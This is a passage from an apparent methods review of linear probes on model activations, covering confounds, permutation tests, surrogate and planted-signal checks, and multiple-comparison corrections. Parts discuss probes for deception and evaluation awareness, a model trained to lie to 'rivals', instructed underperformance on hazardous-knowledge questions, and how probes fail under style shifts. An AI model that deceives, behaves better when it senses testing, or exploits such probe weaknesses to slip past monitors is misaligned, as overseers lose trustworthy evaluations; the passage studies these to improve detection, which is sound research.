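In practice, η might be estimated by asking several people to label each example. With too few people, the classes look more distinct than they are. Suppose an example is ambiguous, with η = ½. Three people will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, which gives an estimated error of 0. Otherwise they will split two to one, which gives 1/3. The average estimate is 25% instead of 50%. With 50 people it is 44%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the bias is always downward but shrinks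 quickly with more labels if most examples are clear-cut. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with about 50 labels per image, the bias is at most 0.3 percentage points.

A probe's own probabilities are a poor substitute for the true class probabilities when estimating the Bayes error. An overconfident probe that always reports 1% or 99% gives an estimate of 1% even if it is guessing. Calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, is not enough to make the estimate accurate. Ushio and colleagues note that a classifier that always reports the overall frequency of the class is perfectly calibrated. If the classes are equally common, its estimate is 50% however far apart they are.

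Soft labels from people also describe the text they read, not the model's activations. This matters less than one would expect, for a reason that also undermines the Bayes error as a measure of what a model represents.

### Why every layer can have the same Bayes error

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) describes a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) about decoder-only transformers, the type used for most language models, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. Under the theorem, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when the initial weights are chosen randomly in the usual way, and training does not introduce any. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared billions of pairs of activations in six full-size models and found no matches.

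An ideal classifier could therefore work out the prompt from the activation and then the label from the prompt. If the text determines whether a statement is true, the Bayes error for "true" is zero at every layer after attention has combined the tokens. It is also zero for "the number of letters is divisible by seven", which the model has no obvious reason to represent. If the text leaves doubt about the label, every layer has the same Bayes error as the text, so a soft-label estimate that ignores the activations is right for every layer.

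The theorem covers complete activations at the last token, computed exactly. It doesn't cover averages over tokens or projections to a few dimensions, which can lose information. Two activations may also differ by so little that no practical classifier could tell them apart. Even with these limits, a low Bayes error doesn't show that the model represents a concept, since the error could be low simply because the activation still contains the text.

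Probe accuracy nevertheless changes from layer to layer. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) explains how this can happen. Processing the data, including by projection, cannot lower the Bayes error, but the paper proves that it can improve a classifier trained on a limited number of examples. The classifier estimates the two class means and assigns each new example to the nearer one. In the case above, with means three standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions and 100 training examples per class, the paper's formula gives an error of 32%. If an earlier step reduces the data to 100 dimensions and keeps the whole difference between the means, the error falls to 9%, while the Bayes error stays at 6.7%.

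A layer could likewise make a label easier for a probe to read without adding information about it. The layer where the label is easiest to read may not be the one where the model depends on it most. Jiang compared these layers in small pretrained models fine-tuned on tasks such as bracket depth. In every model, the layer with the highest probe accuracy differed from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage, usually by several layers.

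### Limited probes and untrained networks

Researchers restrict the probe because an unrestricted classifier could recover anything in the text. A linear probe can't reconstruct a prompt and then reason about it, so it succeeds only if the label is available as a weighted sum of coordinates. The model's own layers also take weighted sums of the residual stream, so a neuron in the next layer could use the same direction in a single step. Training on few examples restricts the probe further, and scoring it by description length favors labels that are easy to find.

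Some labels are easy to read from any network that combines its input tokens. The depth of nested brackets is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Jiang points out that depth is easy to read from any representation that contains these two counts, which may be why probes on the transformer succeeded from the first layer. Similarly, random attention weights would still mix some trace of the word "not" into the last token's activation, and a linear probe could learn to detect it.

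To measure this, a researcher can repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. This network also almost surely gives every prompt its own activation, so its Bayes error is the same as the trained model's. The number of dimensions, the probe and the examples also stay the same. If the probe scores 95% on the trained model and 93% on the untrained one, training has done little to make the label readable. If it scores 55% on the untrained network, its high accuracy on the trained model depends mostly on what the model learned. The baseline should repeat the same choice of layer and use several sets of random weights, since one set may be unusually good or bad.

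A trained model may use a concept even if a probe for it scores high on the untrained network, because models can use information that is easy to read from their input. If the probe scores much higher after training, the gain may come from topic, plausibility or style, which training also makes easier to read.

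## Real separation that comes from something other than the concept

A probe trained on true and false statements can use anything that distinguishes the two sets. A researcher who calls its direction "truth" is assuming that the sets differ in nothing else the probe could use. More training data or held-out examples from the same source cannot test this assumption, because they would contain the same confounds.

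### Two labels that agree on every example

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a confound matches the concept perfectly. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user who is either an "ally" or a "rival" asks for it. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. In conversations with allies, the rewarded answer always equals the secret bit, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

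In conversations with rivals, the secret bit and the answer the model should give are opposites. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. On rival conversations, the probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 for the secret bit, and therefore 0.994 for the answer the model should give. The low AUC doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the secret bit, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation detected it with an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, but extra ally conversations alone would not have distinguished the two labels.

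When the labels agree, a probe may follow either one. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes detected the secret bit with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Even these results don't show that the models have beliefs about the truth, because the prompt contains the bit and a probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

### Harmful requests and matched pairs

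Researchers often build a "harmfulness" direction from separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts, which also differ in topic and style. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested such directions in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Schwarz used separate prompts to compute the direction, choose the layer and measure the result, so neither overfitting nor the choice of layer can explain the directions' high scores on held-out prompts.

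Schwarz then applied the same directions to 163 matched pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same topic and similar wording, but only one seeks a harmful outcome.

| Model | AUC between the two collections | AUC on the matched pairs | Pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.998 | 0.590 | 66% |
| Mistral | 0.996 | 0.605 | 72% |
| Qwen | 0.999 | 0.690 | 85% |

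The AUC on the pairs compares every harmful prompt with every harmless one, including those on other topics. It is lower than the share of pairs ranked correctly because a harmless question about a dangerous topic can outscore a harmful question about a milder one. If the scores are roughly normal, the gap between the two columns implies that about 70% to 80% of the variation in scores is shared by the two prompts in a pair. The direction therefore mostly measures something like how dangerous the topic sounds, and to a small extent what the user wants to do. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the harmful prompts would also flag more than three quarters of the harmless ones in every model.

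Mislabelled pairs could explain some of the fall in AUC. On the 70 pairs where a separate safety classifier agreed that one prompt was unsafe and the other safe, the AUC was higher, at 0.656 to 0.819, but still far below 0.99. The three models gave harmful help on 26% to 61% of the harmful prompts in these pairs and at most 1.4% of the harmless ones, so the prompts clearly differ in harm.

Matched pairs can also have confounds. Schwarz trained new activation classifiers on the pairs, and they reached AUCs of 0.888 to 0.929 on pairs left out of training. Classifiers that used only the frequencies of words or letter sequences reached about 0.85, so the harmful and harmless versions still differed in wording. A language model had drafted the pairs in batches. When Schwarz left a whole batch out of training, the activation classifiers fell to between 0.661 and 0.780 and the text classifiers to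 about 0.58. The activations may therefore contain some information about harm that cannot be inferred from the wording alone. But a small general-purpose sentence encoder scored 0.681 on the same test, so this information may not be specific to the three models.

The low scores on matched pairs apply to only one direction in the activations. In a later version of the paper, Schwarz tested a mean difference corrected for the covariance, computed from a separate reference collection, on 70 newly generated pairs. Its AUC was 0.95 to 0.97. Schwarz also changed the reference data and how tokens were averaged, so the covariance correction may not explain all of the improvement. Methods of this type still blocked 9 to 18 of the 70 harmless requests.

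### Evaluation awareness

A model with evaluation awareness can tell when someone is testing it. If it behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, safety tests become misleading. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this ability in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They computed mean-difference directions at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the layer where they best separated a standard set of testing and deployment prompts.

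Their chosen probe had an AUC of 0.816 on that set, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation and was not just exploiting spurious correlations.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined the same prompts. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are requests from real users. A classifier using only which words appeared in each prompt separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Length alone gave an AUC of only 0.595, close to what Nguyen and colleagues found, so their baselines were too weak to reveal that vocabulary alone could separate the prompts.

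A text baseline like this shows what a probe could use in the prompts, but not what it does use. Noël trained the text classifier on labelled prompts from the set, whereas Nguyen and colleagues computed their direction from other examples. Their probe may well respond to evaluation itself, but it could also get a high AUC on this set by responding to multiple-choice questions.

Noël also tested how well a direction could score without any information about evaluation. In a test similar to a control task, Noël took the contrasting pairs from an earlier study by Manek and randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as "testing", then ran this on four Qwen2.5 models. As in the original study, the score was the best layer's AUC, with the direction reversed if it scored below 0.5. In Qwen2.5-7B, the published direction had an AUC of 0.69, and the scrambled directions averaged between 0.70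 and 0.72, depending on the prompt format.

Nguyen and colleagues chose their probe's layer using the same prompts on which they report its AUC, so the comparable baseline is probably well above 0.517. The probe's AUC of 0.816 is higher than the scrambled directions reached in Qwen2.5-7B, but a fair comparison would require scrambled directions from Llama-3.3-70B.

In the main experiment, Noël varied the prompts used to build the direction, combining six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use and placing all 36 combinations around the same task text. In the Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), 21 combinations made larger models look more aware of evaluation and 15 made them look less aware. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Wording can therefore explain why two published studies disagreed about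 whether awareness rises with size.

Only 0.8% of the variance in Noël's scores came from consistent differences between models. Much more came from changes in the models' ranking from one wording to another, so testing more prompts with the same wording would not make the comparison reliable. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would need about nine wordings, even on the generous assumption that models differ as much as published scores suggest.

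These results are strong evidence against comparing models by a single score, but, as Noël accepts, they don't show that models fail to represent evaluation. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, while random directions in so many dimensions would average near zero. The directions therefore share something, which could be a representation of evaluation or a more superficial property of the prompts. An earlier finding that scores rise with model size across 15 models also held after a correction for choosing the best layer, and the correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56.

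*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* covers more models and tests whether the direction affects what they write. It built each direction from 16 pairs of prompts that introduce either "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", then scored it on benchmark questions and real user requests. The questions and requests also differ in format, so the AUCs above 0.7 are open to the same objection. Adding the direction to the activations made models mention being evaluated more often, raising the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. This is evidence that the direction can influence a model's output, but a direction built partly from the words "AI evaluator" might do that even if ordinary benchmark questions never activated an idea of being tested. The probe's score had a correlation below 0.19 across prompts with how much the model said about being evaluated, and in four of the six models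 random directions did at least as well.

Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding their probe directions restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding prompt text that suggested real deployment restored 83%.

The dispute is hard to settle because format is a legitimate clue that a prompt is a test. A model that recognised tests would presumably notice multiple-choice options. It is harder to tell whether the model combines such clues into a general representation of being tested or just represents each format separately. A better test would build the direction from some of Noël's wordings and score it on others, with the same task text for both classes. If the direction still separated testing from deployment when the wordings had few words in common, format and vocabulary would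 be much less likely explanations.

### Sentences with and without demographic markers

Hai and Li's probes reached an AUC of 1.000 in every case on matched sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". These sentences differ only in the marker, so topic and length cannot explain the score. The activations clearly retain enough information to identify the marker.

A perfect score doesn't show that a model associates doctors with men. It might not even show that the model represents gender in general. If the same marker words appear in both the training and test sentences, a probe could learn each word's effect on the average activation separately. Training on some marker pairs and testing on others would be a stricter test.

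The score is also a poor measure of the size of the separation. For Gaussian classes, the AUC already exceeds 0.997 at a separation of four standard deviations, so two models with separations of 5 and 40 would both appear perfect. Hai and Li therefore recommend against using such scores to rank models.

The fall to between 0.67 and 0.73 on their mixed sets, where 70% of the sentences had no marker and random labels, doesn't mean that the original probes had detected the wrong property. If α is the share of marked sentences, s is the separation between the marked groups and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the best possible AUC under their Gaussian model is

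α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + ½(1 − α)².

The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences have a marker, only one does, or neither does. With α = 0.3, the formula gives 0.722 for s = 4 and approaches the ideal probe's 0.755 as s grows.

Neither experiment directly measures stereotypes. That would require unmarked sentences with meaningful labels, such as whether most people in the occupation are women. Hai and Li ran a separate check of this kind using lists of stereotyped occupations.

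### Concept detectors that can do without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied 148 visual concepts in the image network ResNet50. For each concept, such as "horse", they trained a probe on images with and without it. They then collected the images without horses that the probe had wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without horses. This second probe could detect horses in new images, although none of its training images contained one. Across all the concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probes.

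The two probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.62. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated content, which for a horse might be a field or a fence. This is plausible, but some of the similarity comes from how they chose the second probe's positive examples. They picked images that the first probe scored highly, so the second direction would tend to resemble the first even if those scores were partly noise. The experiment still shows that high accuracy on ordinary photographs can't establish that a direction represents the named object.

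A similar problem affects detectors of hallucinated answers. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined ReDeEP, then a leading detector based on a model's internal states. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked model answers that the supplied documents do not support. Its three tasks have very different hallucination rates. The table shows their results for LLaMA-2 7B.

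| Task | Answers with hallucinations | AUC of ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text from structured data | 86% | 0.395 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.636 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.577 |
| All tasks together | | 0.732 |

A rule that labels every answer to the structured-data task as hallucinated, and every other answer as correct, has an AUC of 0.712 on the whole dataset, even though it ignores the content of the answers. The prompts for that task contain data in JSON, a recognisable format, and a linear probe could identify them perfectly from the activations. Most of ReDeEP's overall AUC could therefore come from recognising the task.

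Dubanowska and colleagues' own logistic-regression probe had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69 within the individual tasks, so there may be a modest signal that doesn't depend on task type. But on SQuAD, a different set of questions about short passages, its AUC was 0.514. They recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on the training data, and testing it on a dataset not used in training or tuning.

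Another useful check is to remove information that the concept depends on. Whether a document supports an answer depends on both, so a detector shouldn't do well from the answer alone. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* applied this check to questions about long financial documents. The answers alone accounted for 80.6% of a probe's improvement over the baseline. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers, the answers alone were much less informative.

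### What a failed transfer test means

Applying an unchanged probe to data built another way can expose a confound, but only if the new data lacks that confound. For example, a probe for testing that works on two sets of multiple-choice tests may be detecting the multiple-choice format rather than testing in general. If the probe fails on the new data, it may have relied on a confound, or the model may encode the concept differently in the new setting.

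Tests of deception probes support both explanations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the text's style changed. Probes trained on several styles reached average AUCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. The information was therefore still present after the style changed, and the original probes failed because their training data was too narrow.

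*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that different forms of deception need different probes. Across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Choosing one probe for all forms of deception raised the AUC by 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each form raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is probably too optimistic because the probes were chosen after seeing their results. But specialised probes also often beat the baseline on synthetic data where the form was known in advance. If the model does encode these forms differently, a probe for one could fail on another even if it didn't rely on a confound.

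Examples that contain the suspected confound but not the concept can help separate these explanations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that one of its probes gave much lower scores to ordinary responses on unrelated topics, and warned that the probe may partly detect text related to deception rather than deception itself. Honest answers to questions about lying would test this directly. If they score as high as actual lies, the probe is at least partly detecting the topic.

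Training a new probe on the second dataset can show whether the concept is still readable there. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, a probe trained on both datasets can test whether one direction works for both. But training a separate probe for each setting can create differences that have little to do with the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 instructions about deceiving rivals and trained a new probe for each, using only ally conversations. The new probes' AUCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, whereas a single probe trained under another instruction and reused without retraining never fell below 0.875. Under one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused probe 0.986, although both had classified held-out ally conversations perfectly.

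## Validation tests that expose false separation

A permutation test shows how large a metric becomes when the labels have no connection to the activations. It can account for small samples, overfitting and the choice of layer at once, but only if the researcher repeats every step that used the labels after each shuffle of the labels.

### The permutation test

The test has four steps:

1. Compute the metric T with the real labels.
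2. Reassign the labels at random, keeping the same number of examples in each class.
3. Repeat the analysis, starting from the first step that used the labels, and record the new value of the metric.
4. Do this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled values that are at least T) / (1 + B).

Adding 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so the p-value is never zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

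Researchers most often go wrong at step 3. In the earlier noise example, projecting 200 activations onto the line through the two class means put identical classes about nine standard deviations apart. If the researcher then shuffles the labels of the 200 projected values, the shuffled classes will be about 0.1 standard deviations apart. None of 999 shuffles will come close to nine standard deviations, so the p-value is 0.001 even though the classes don't differ.

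The projection was built from the real labels, so it favours them over any other labelling. If the researcher recomputes the class means and the projection after each shuffle, nearly all the shuffled separations lie between 8.8 and 9.3, so the real value is not unusual.

Any choice of layer, number of components, penalty or sign of a direction also needs to be repeated if it used the labels. Ordinary PCA doesn't use the labels, so there is no need to repeat it.

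*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows that choosing the best layer can inflate a probe's AUC. It trained probes to detect whether answers to medical questions were correct, then retrained them on shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer's AUC averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one case. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the finding still holds, but a best-layer AUC of 0.60 would have been weak evidence.

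*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a more careful design to predict, from a single activation, how a model will respond to a conflict of values. Its probes have 8,192 inputs but only 100 examples, so the study scores them on held-out examples, chooses the penalty within the training data, and repeats the entire procedure on 200 shuffles at each layer.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, point out that their own permutation test falls short of this. They trained probes to predict whether code written by a language model would pass its tests. The permutation test shuffled the labels but kept the fitted probes' scores, and they chose the best layer using the same scores they reported. Those scores came from examples outside each probe's training set, so the error is much smaller than in the noise example. But the permutation test still ignores the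 variation from fitting the probes and choosing the layer. They therefore do not claim statistical significance, and say that a valid test would have to refit the probes on each shuffle and evaluate the choice of layer separately.

### A test that repeats the whole search

In their main test, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad compare eight knowledge-oriented exam subjects with eight reasoning-oriented ones. They repeat every step of the analysis for all 12,870 ways to divide the 16 subjects into two labelled groups of eight. For each division, they recompute the ratio of mean difference to spread at every layer, choose the site with the largest ratio, and refit a probe there with whole subjects held out.

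With the real division, the probes scored between 0.78 and 0.81 in all five models (p-values of 0.0016 to 0.0042). This is strong evidence that the activations differ between the two groups of subjects, but a matched classifier given only the text of the questions scored 0.755, so it is not evidence that the models have a reasoning mode. The activations improved on this classifier by 0.017 to 0.070. When the researchers repeated the comparison for every division, the p-values for the improvement were between 0.18 and 0.44.

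The permutation test worked correctly both times, but the two p-values concern different hypotheses. A small p-value for the probe's score is evidence against the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations, but that hypothesis can be false simply because questions with different labels are worded differently.

### What may be shuffled

Shuffling the labels is a valid test only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every rearrangement of the labels would be equally likely if there were no real effect. Tokens from the same prompt and prompts written from the same template break this condition.

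Suppose a researcher has many prompts in each class, takes 50 tokens from each prompt, and shuffles the labels of individual tokens. If two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2 on the measured score, the variance of a class mean is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times what it would be if the tokens were independent. The true standard error is therefore 3.3 times the one estimated from the shuffles. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 55%.

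The remedy is to keep related examples together when shuffling labels and when splitting the data into training and test sets. All tokens from a prompt get the same new label, and so do all prompts from a template if each template belongs to one class. Grouped this way, the data often contain few independent examples. With five templates per class, there are 126 distinct ways to divide them into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. With two per class, there are three ways, and the smallest p-value is 0.33. With one template per class, no test can separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the template.

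If every group contains all the classes, the researcher can shuffle labels within groups instead. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) trains a classifier to identify how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, using four labels such as "favors" and "challenges". For each scenario, it randomly permutes the four labels and applies the same permutation to every case, so cases that shared a label still share one. In one of its tests, it also chooses the classifier's penalty again for each of the 1,000 permutations.

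Neuroscientists face the same issue with the images they show to their subjects. Schütt and colleagues treat the images as a random sample and resample both images and subjects, because otherwise the conclusions would apply only to the images in the experiment. Similarly, the evidence for a claim about true statements in general depends on how many independent kinds of statement were tested, and adding tokens can't make up for testing too few kinds.

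### Braun's contamination probe

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a permutation test can fail even when the probe is refitted on each shuffle. Braun wanted to detect contamination, which means that a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. The idea is to train probes to distinguish the suspect questions from similar ones the model has not seen, since the activations might show whether it has memorised the suspect questions.

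The two sets of questions may also differ in wording, so Braun trained a control classifier on surface features and subtracted its accuracy from the probe's. The first candidate test statistic was the largest difference across all layers. Braun tried it on simulated activations with 96 dimensions and no contamination, where a test at the 5% level should give a false positive about 5% of the time.

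| Number of control features | Accuracy of the control classifier | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 0.03 |
| 400 | 60.9% | 0.53 |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 0.99 |

A larger control has more weights to estimate from the same few hundred questions, so it is less accurate on new ones. Subtracting its accuracy from the probe's then leaves some of the surface difference in the result, and this looks like memorisation. The permutation test doesn't correct for this because shuffling the labels also removes the surface difference, so the probe and the control are both at chance, whatever the control's size.

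Braun then made four changes, each after measuring how a simpler method failed:

- The statistic became a weighted sum of the probe's accuracy at each layer, with weights that add up to zero. The control's accuracy is the same at every layer, so it cancels. The false-positive rate fell to at most 0.025 for every size of control. The statistic now measures whether separation grows with depth, not how large it is.
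- Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read with depth. When they became easier, the false-positive rate rose as high as 0.72. Braun therefore divided the unseen questions into two halves that differed in a surface feature, measured how well probes separated the halves at each layer, and subtracted this "placebo" profile. The rate returned to 0.05.
- The null distribution came from refitting the probe on shuffled labels. Resampling the questions while keeping the fitted probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% to 2.5% for the permutation test.
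- The placebo used as many questions as the main comparison. Using half as many raised the false-positive rate from 0.07 to 0.22 in one of the two simulators.

In simulations, the corrected protocol detected a separation of one to two percentage points between the first layer and the best one about 80% of the time. Most of these error rates come from only 40 to 60 simulated datasets, so small differences between them mean little.

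Another problem appeared in the tests on real models. Braun used versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had deliberately added a random part of the PIQA test set to the training data, either 7 or 50 times. Because the selection was random, the inserted and withheld questions should not differ in wording, and the control classifier did perform close to chance. Braun ran four tests, using either the full text or only the question for each number of copies. One test gave p = 0.0075.

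That result was suspicious because it came from the version with 7 copies, while the version with 50 copies showed nothing significant. Using only the question in the 7-copy version reversed the sign of the effect. The significance depended on the placebo profile, which Braun had estimated from one random split and reused for every shuffle. Across eight splits, the standard deviation of the subtracted correction was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null, so the correction was less certain than the result it was meant to correct.

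Including this uncertainty makes the significant result non-significant at the 0.05 level. In that test, the uncertainty's standard deviation was 1.31 times the null's, so the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times the null's. This puts the result about 1.5 standard deviations from zero instead of about 2.4. When Braun added random noise of the measured size to each shuffled value, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Correcting for the four tests would not have revealed the problem, since 4 × 0.0075 is 0.03, which is still below 0.05.

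This did not appear in the simulations because they split the questions by a feature closely related to the one that varied. In real text, the chosen feature is only a rough proxy for what varies, so different splits give very different profiles.

The same thing can happen in any study that subtracts a baseline, such as the accuracy of a text-only classifier or the average of a few random directions. If the baseline is an estimate but stays fixed across the shuffles, its error adds nothing to their spread and the null distribution is too narrow. It is best to re-estimate the baseline for each shuffle. If that is impossible, the researcher can measure the baseline's variation separately and add it, as Braun did, but this assumes that the baseline's error is roughly normal and independent of the other errors.

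Braun's final result is that none of the tests showed contamination. The models may still contain some trace of the questions, since a linear probe could miss a weak or nonlinear one.

### Synthetic data without the concept

A researcher can also run the complete analysis on surrogate data, which imitate the real activations but contain no concept. In the simplest version, the researcher computes the mean and covariance of all the activations together, then draws both "classes" from a single Gaussian with those values. The true separation is zero, so any separation in the output is an artefact. Unlike shuffled data, surrogate data can be generated in any quantity, so the researcher can check whether the metric falls towards zero as the sample grows.

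The surrogates must preserve the properties that affect the metric. *Concepts Are Distributions* builds several kinds of surrogate from an image's activations. One repeats the mean activation at every position. Another shuffles each coordinate separately, which preserves every value but destroys the correlations. A third draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

Shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the correlations between coordinates, which can change a metric greatly. In the noise example, the squared false separation along the mean-difference line is proportional to the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured this ratio in four language models at a token just before the answer. The unshuffled ratio was only 4% to 8% of the shuffled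 one. Surrogates shuffled this way would therefore exaggerate the false separation by a factor of about 3.5 to 5, and the separation for a real concept could seem no larger than an artefact.

Gaussian surrogates avoid this problem, but they don't reproduce clusters or rare huge values, so they reveal errors caused by small samples but not those caused by a non-Gaussian shape. A few dominant coordinates can also make them useless. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether particular directions lay within a three-dimensional "moral" subspace by comparing them with random directions that had the same covariance as the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed the same way. The 95th percentile of their scores was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, so a real direction could barely score higher. The main remedy is to rescale each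 coordinate to the same variance.

### Planted features

When a metric shows no feature, the metric may be unable to detect one. A researcher can check this by planting a feature of known size and seeing whether the analysis detects it.

Reblitz-Richardson tested directions already known to belong to the moral subspace. At the token before the answer in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.56. A low score for another direction at this position would therefore not show whether it was related to morality.

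Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad planted differences between two arbitrary groups of exam subjects by shifting one group's activations along a random direction at a fixed site in OLMo 3. They then reran their probe test with an adjustment for wording. Across ten random directions, the test detected none of the shifts of 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations, and five of the ten shifts of 4. In a second version, which also repeated the choice of site, the test detected none of the ten even at 4 standard deviations, because the site with the planted shift never had the largest ratio.

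Their ratio, like Henry's, divides by the spread of all the coordinates, so a large shift along one direction hardly changes it. The experiment also shows that their non-significant results are compatible with quite strong features, as they acknowledge.

Researchers should plant the signal before the first step of the analysis, because a signal planted after PCA cannot show whether PCA would have discarded it. Suppose a researcher keeps the leading principal components of 400 activations with 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance. By the threshold given earlier, the top component cannot pick out a concept unless its two classes are at least 3.6 standard deviations apart.

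Planting a signal at several strengths shows how strong it must be for a test to detect it reliably. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) did this for measurements of a network's state during training. Detection became reliable when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the corresponding component in the real data. The paper's negative result is therefore evidence against an effect that strong, but not against one only twice as strong as that component. It also applies only to linear signals like those planted.

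A researcher can instead leave the activations unchanged and make up the labels. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for studying DNA and RNA sequences, generates labels from five real features and checks that the analysis recovers those features. It also runs the analysis on shuffled labels, where it should find nothing. For language models, the equivalent would be to choose a direction, label activations by their position along it with some added randomness, and run the analysis on those labels. The activations would keep all their real clusters and outliers.

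### Many layers and many concepts

If a researcher tests 10 concepts at 40 layers, about 20 of the 400 tests will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000125. A permutation test would need at least 7,999 shuffles to reach that threshold. The 200 shuffles per layer in *From Behavior to Mechanism* can't give a p-value below about 0.005, so no result could be significant with a Bonferroni correction over 11 or more layers.

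Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary because neighbouring layers give similar results. A better method is to record the largest value across all layers for each shuffle, then compare the largest value from the unshuffled data with these maxima. This maximum test accounts for the similarity between layers because each shuffle preserves it.

The maximum test needs the layers' values to be comparable. In OLMo 3, the largest mean-to-spread ratio had a p-value of 0.072 in this test, even though 90 of the 96 sites were individually significant after a different correction. Some sites probably have large ratios under almost any labelling and so determine the maximum in most shuffles. Converting each site's ratio to a p-value before taking the most extreme one would put the sites on the same scale.

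The correction that gave 90 of 96 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results declared significant, rather than the chance of making any false discovery. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and accepts it and all the smaller ones. If 10 of 100 concepts have p-values of 0.005 or less, all ten pass, whereas Bonferroni would require each p-value to be 0.0005 or less. The procedure suits a search through many concepts when the researcher will follow up each discovery, but it is less suitable for a headline claim about one layer. Braun recommends it for audits of several models or benchmarks.

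The Benjamini–Hochberg correction also needs enough possible shuffles. With five subjects per group, the smallest p-value is 1/126, so at least 16 of 96 sites must reach that minimum for any to pass.

### Removing a direction and refitting the probe

The tests so far check whether a difference is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers often remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much the model's performance falls. Jiang shows that removing the direction doesn't remove the information. In small networks trained to track bracket depth or whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a new probe trained after the removal was almost always as accurate as the original. For bracket depth in a transformer, both probes scored 100%.

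A small drop in performance after removing one direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the model may also read it from another direction. On two of the tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. Jiang then removed one direction after another, refitting the probe each time, until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 directions were gone. The models lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine out of ten cases, compared with at most 4% when random subspaces of the same size were removed.

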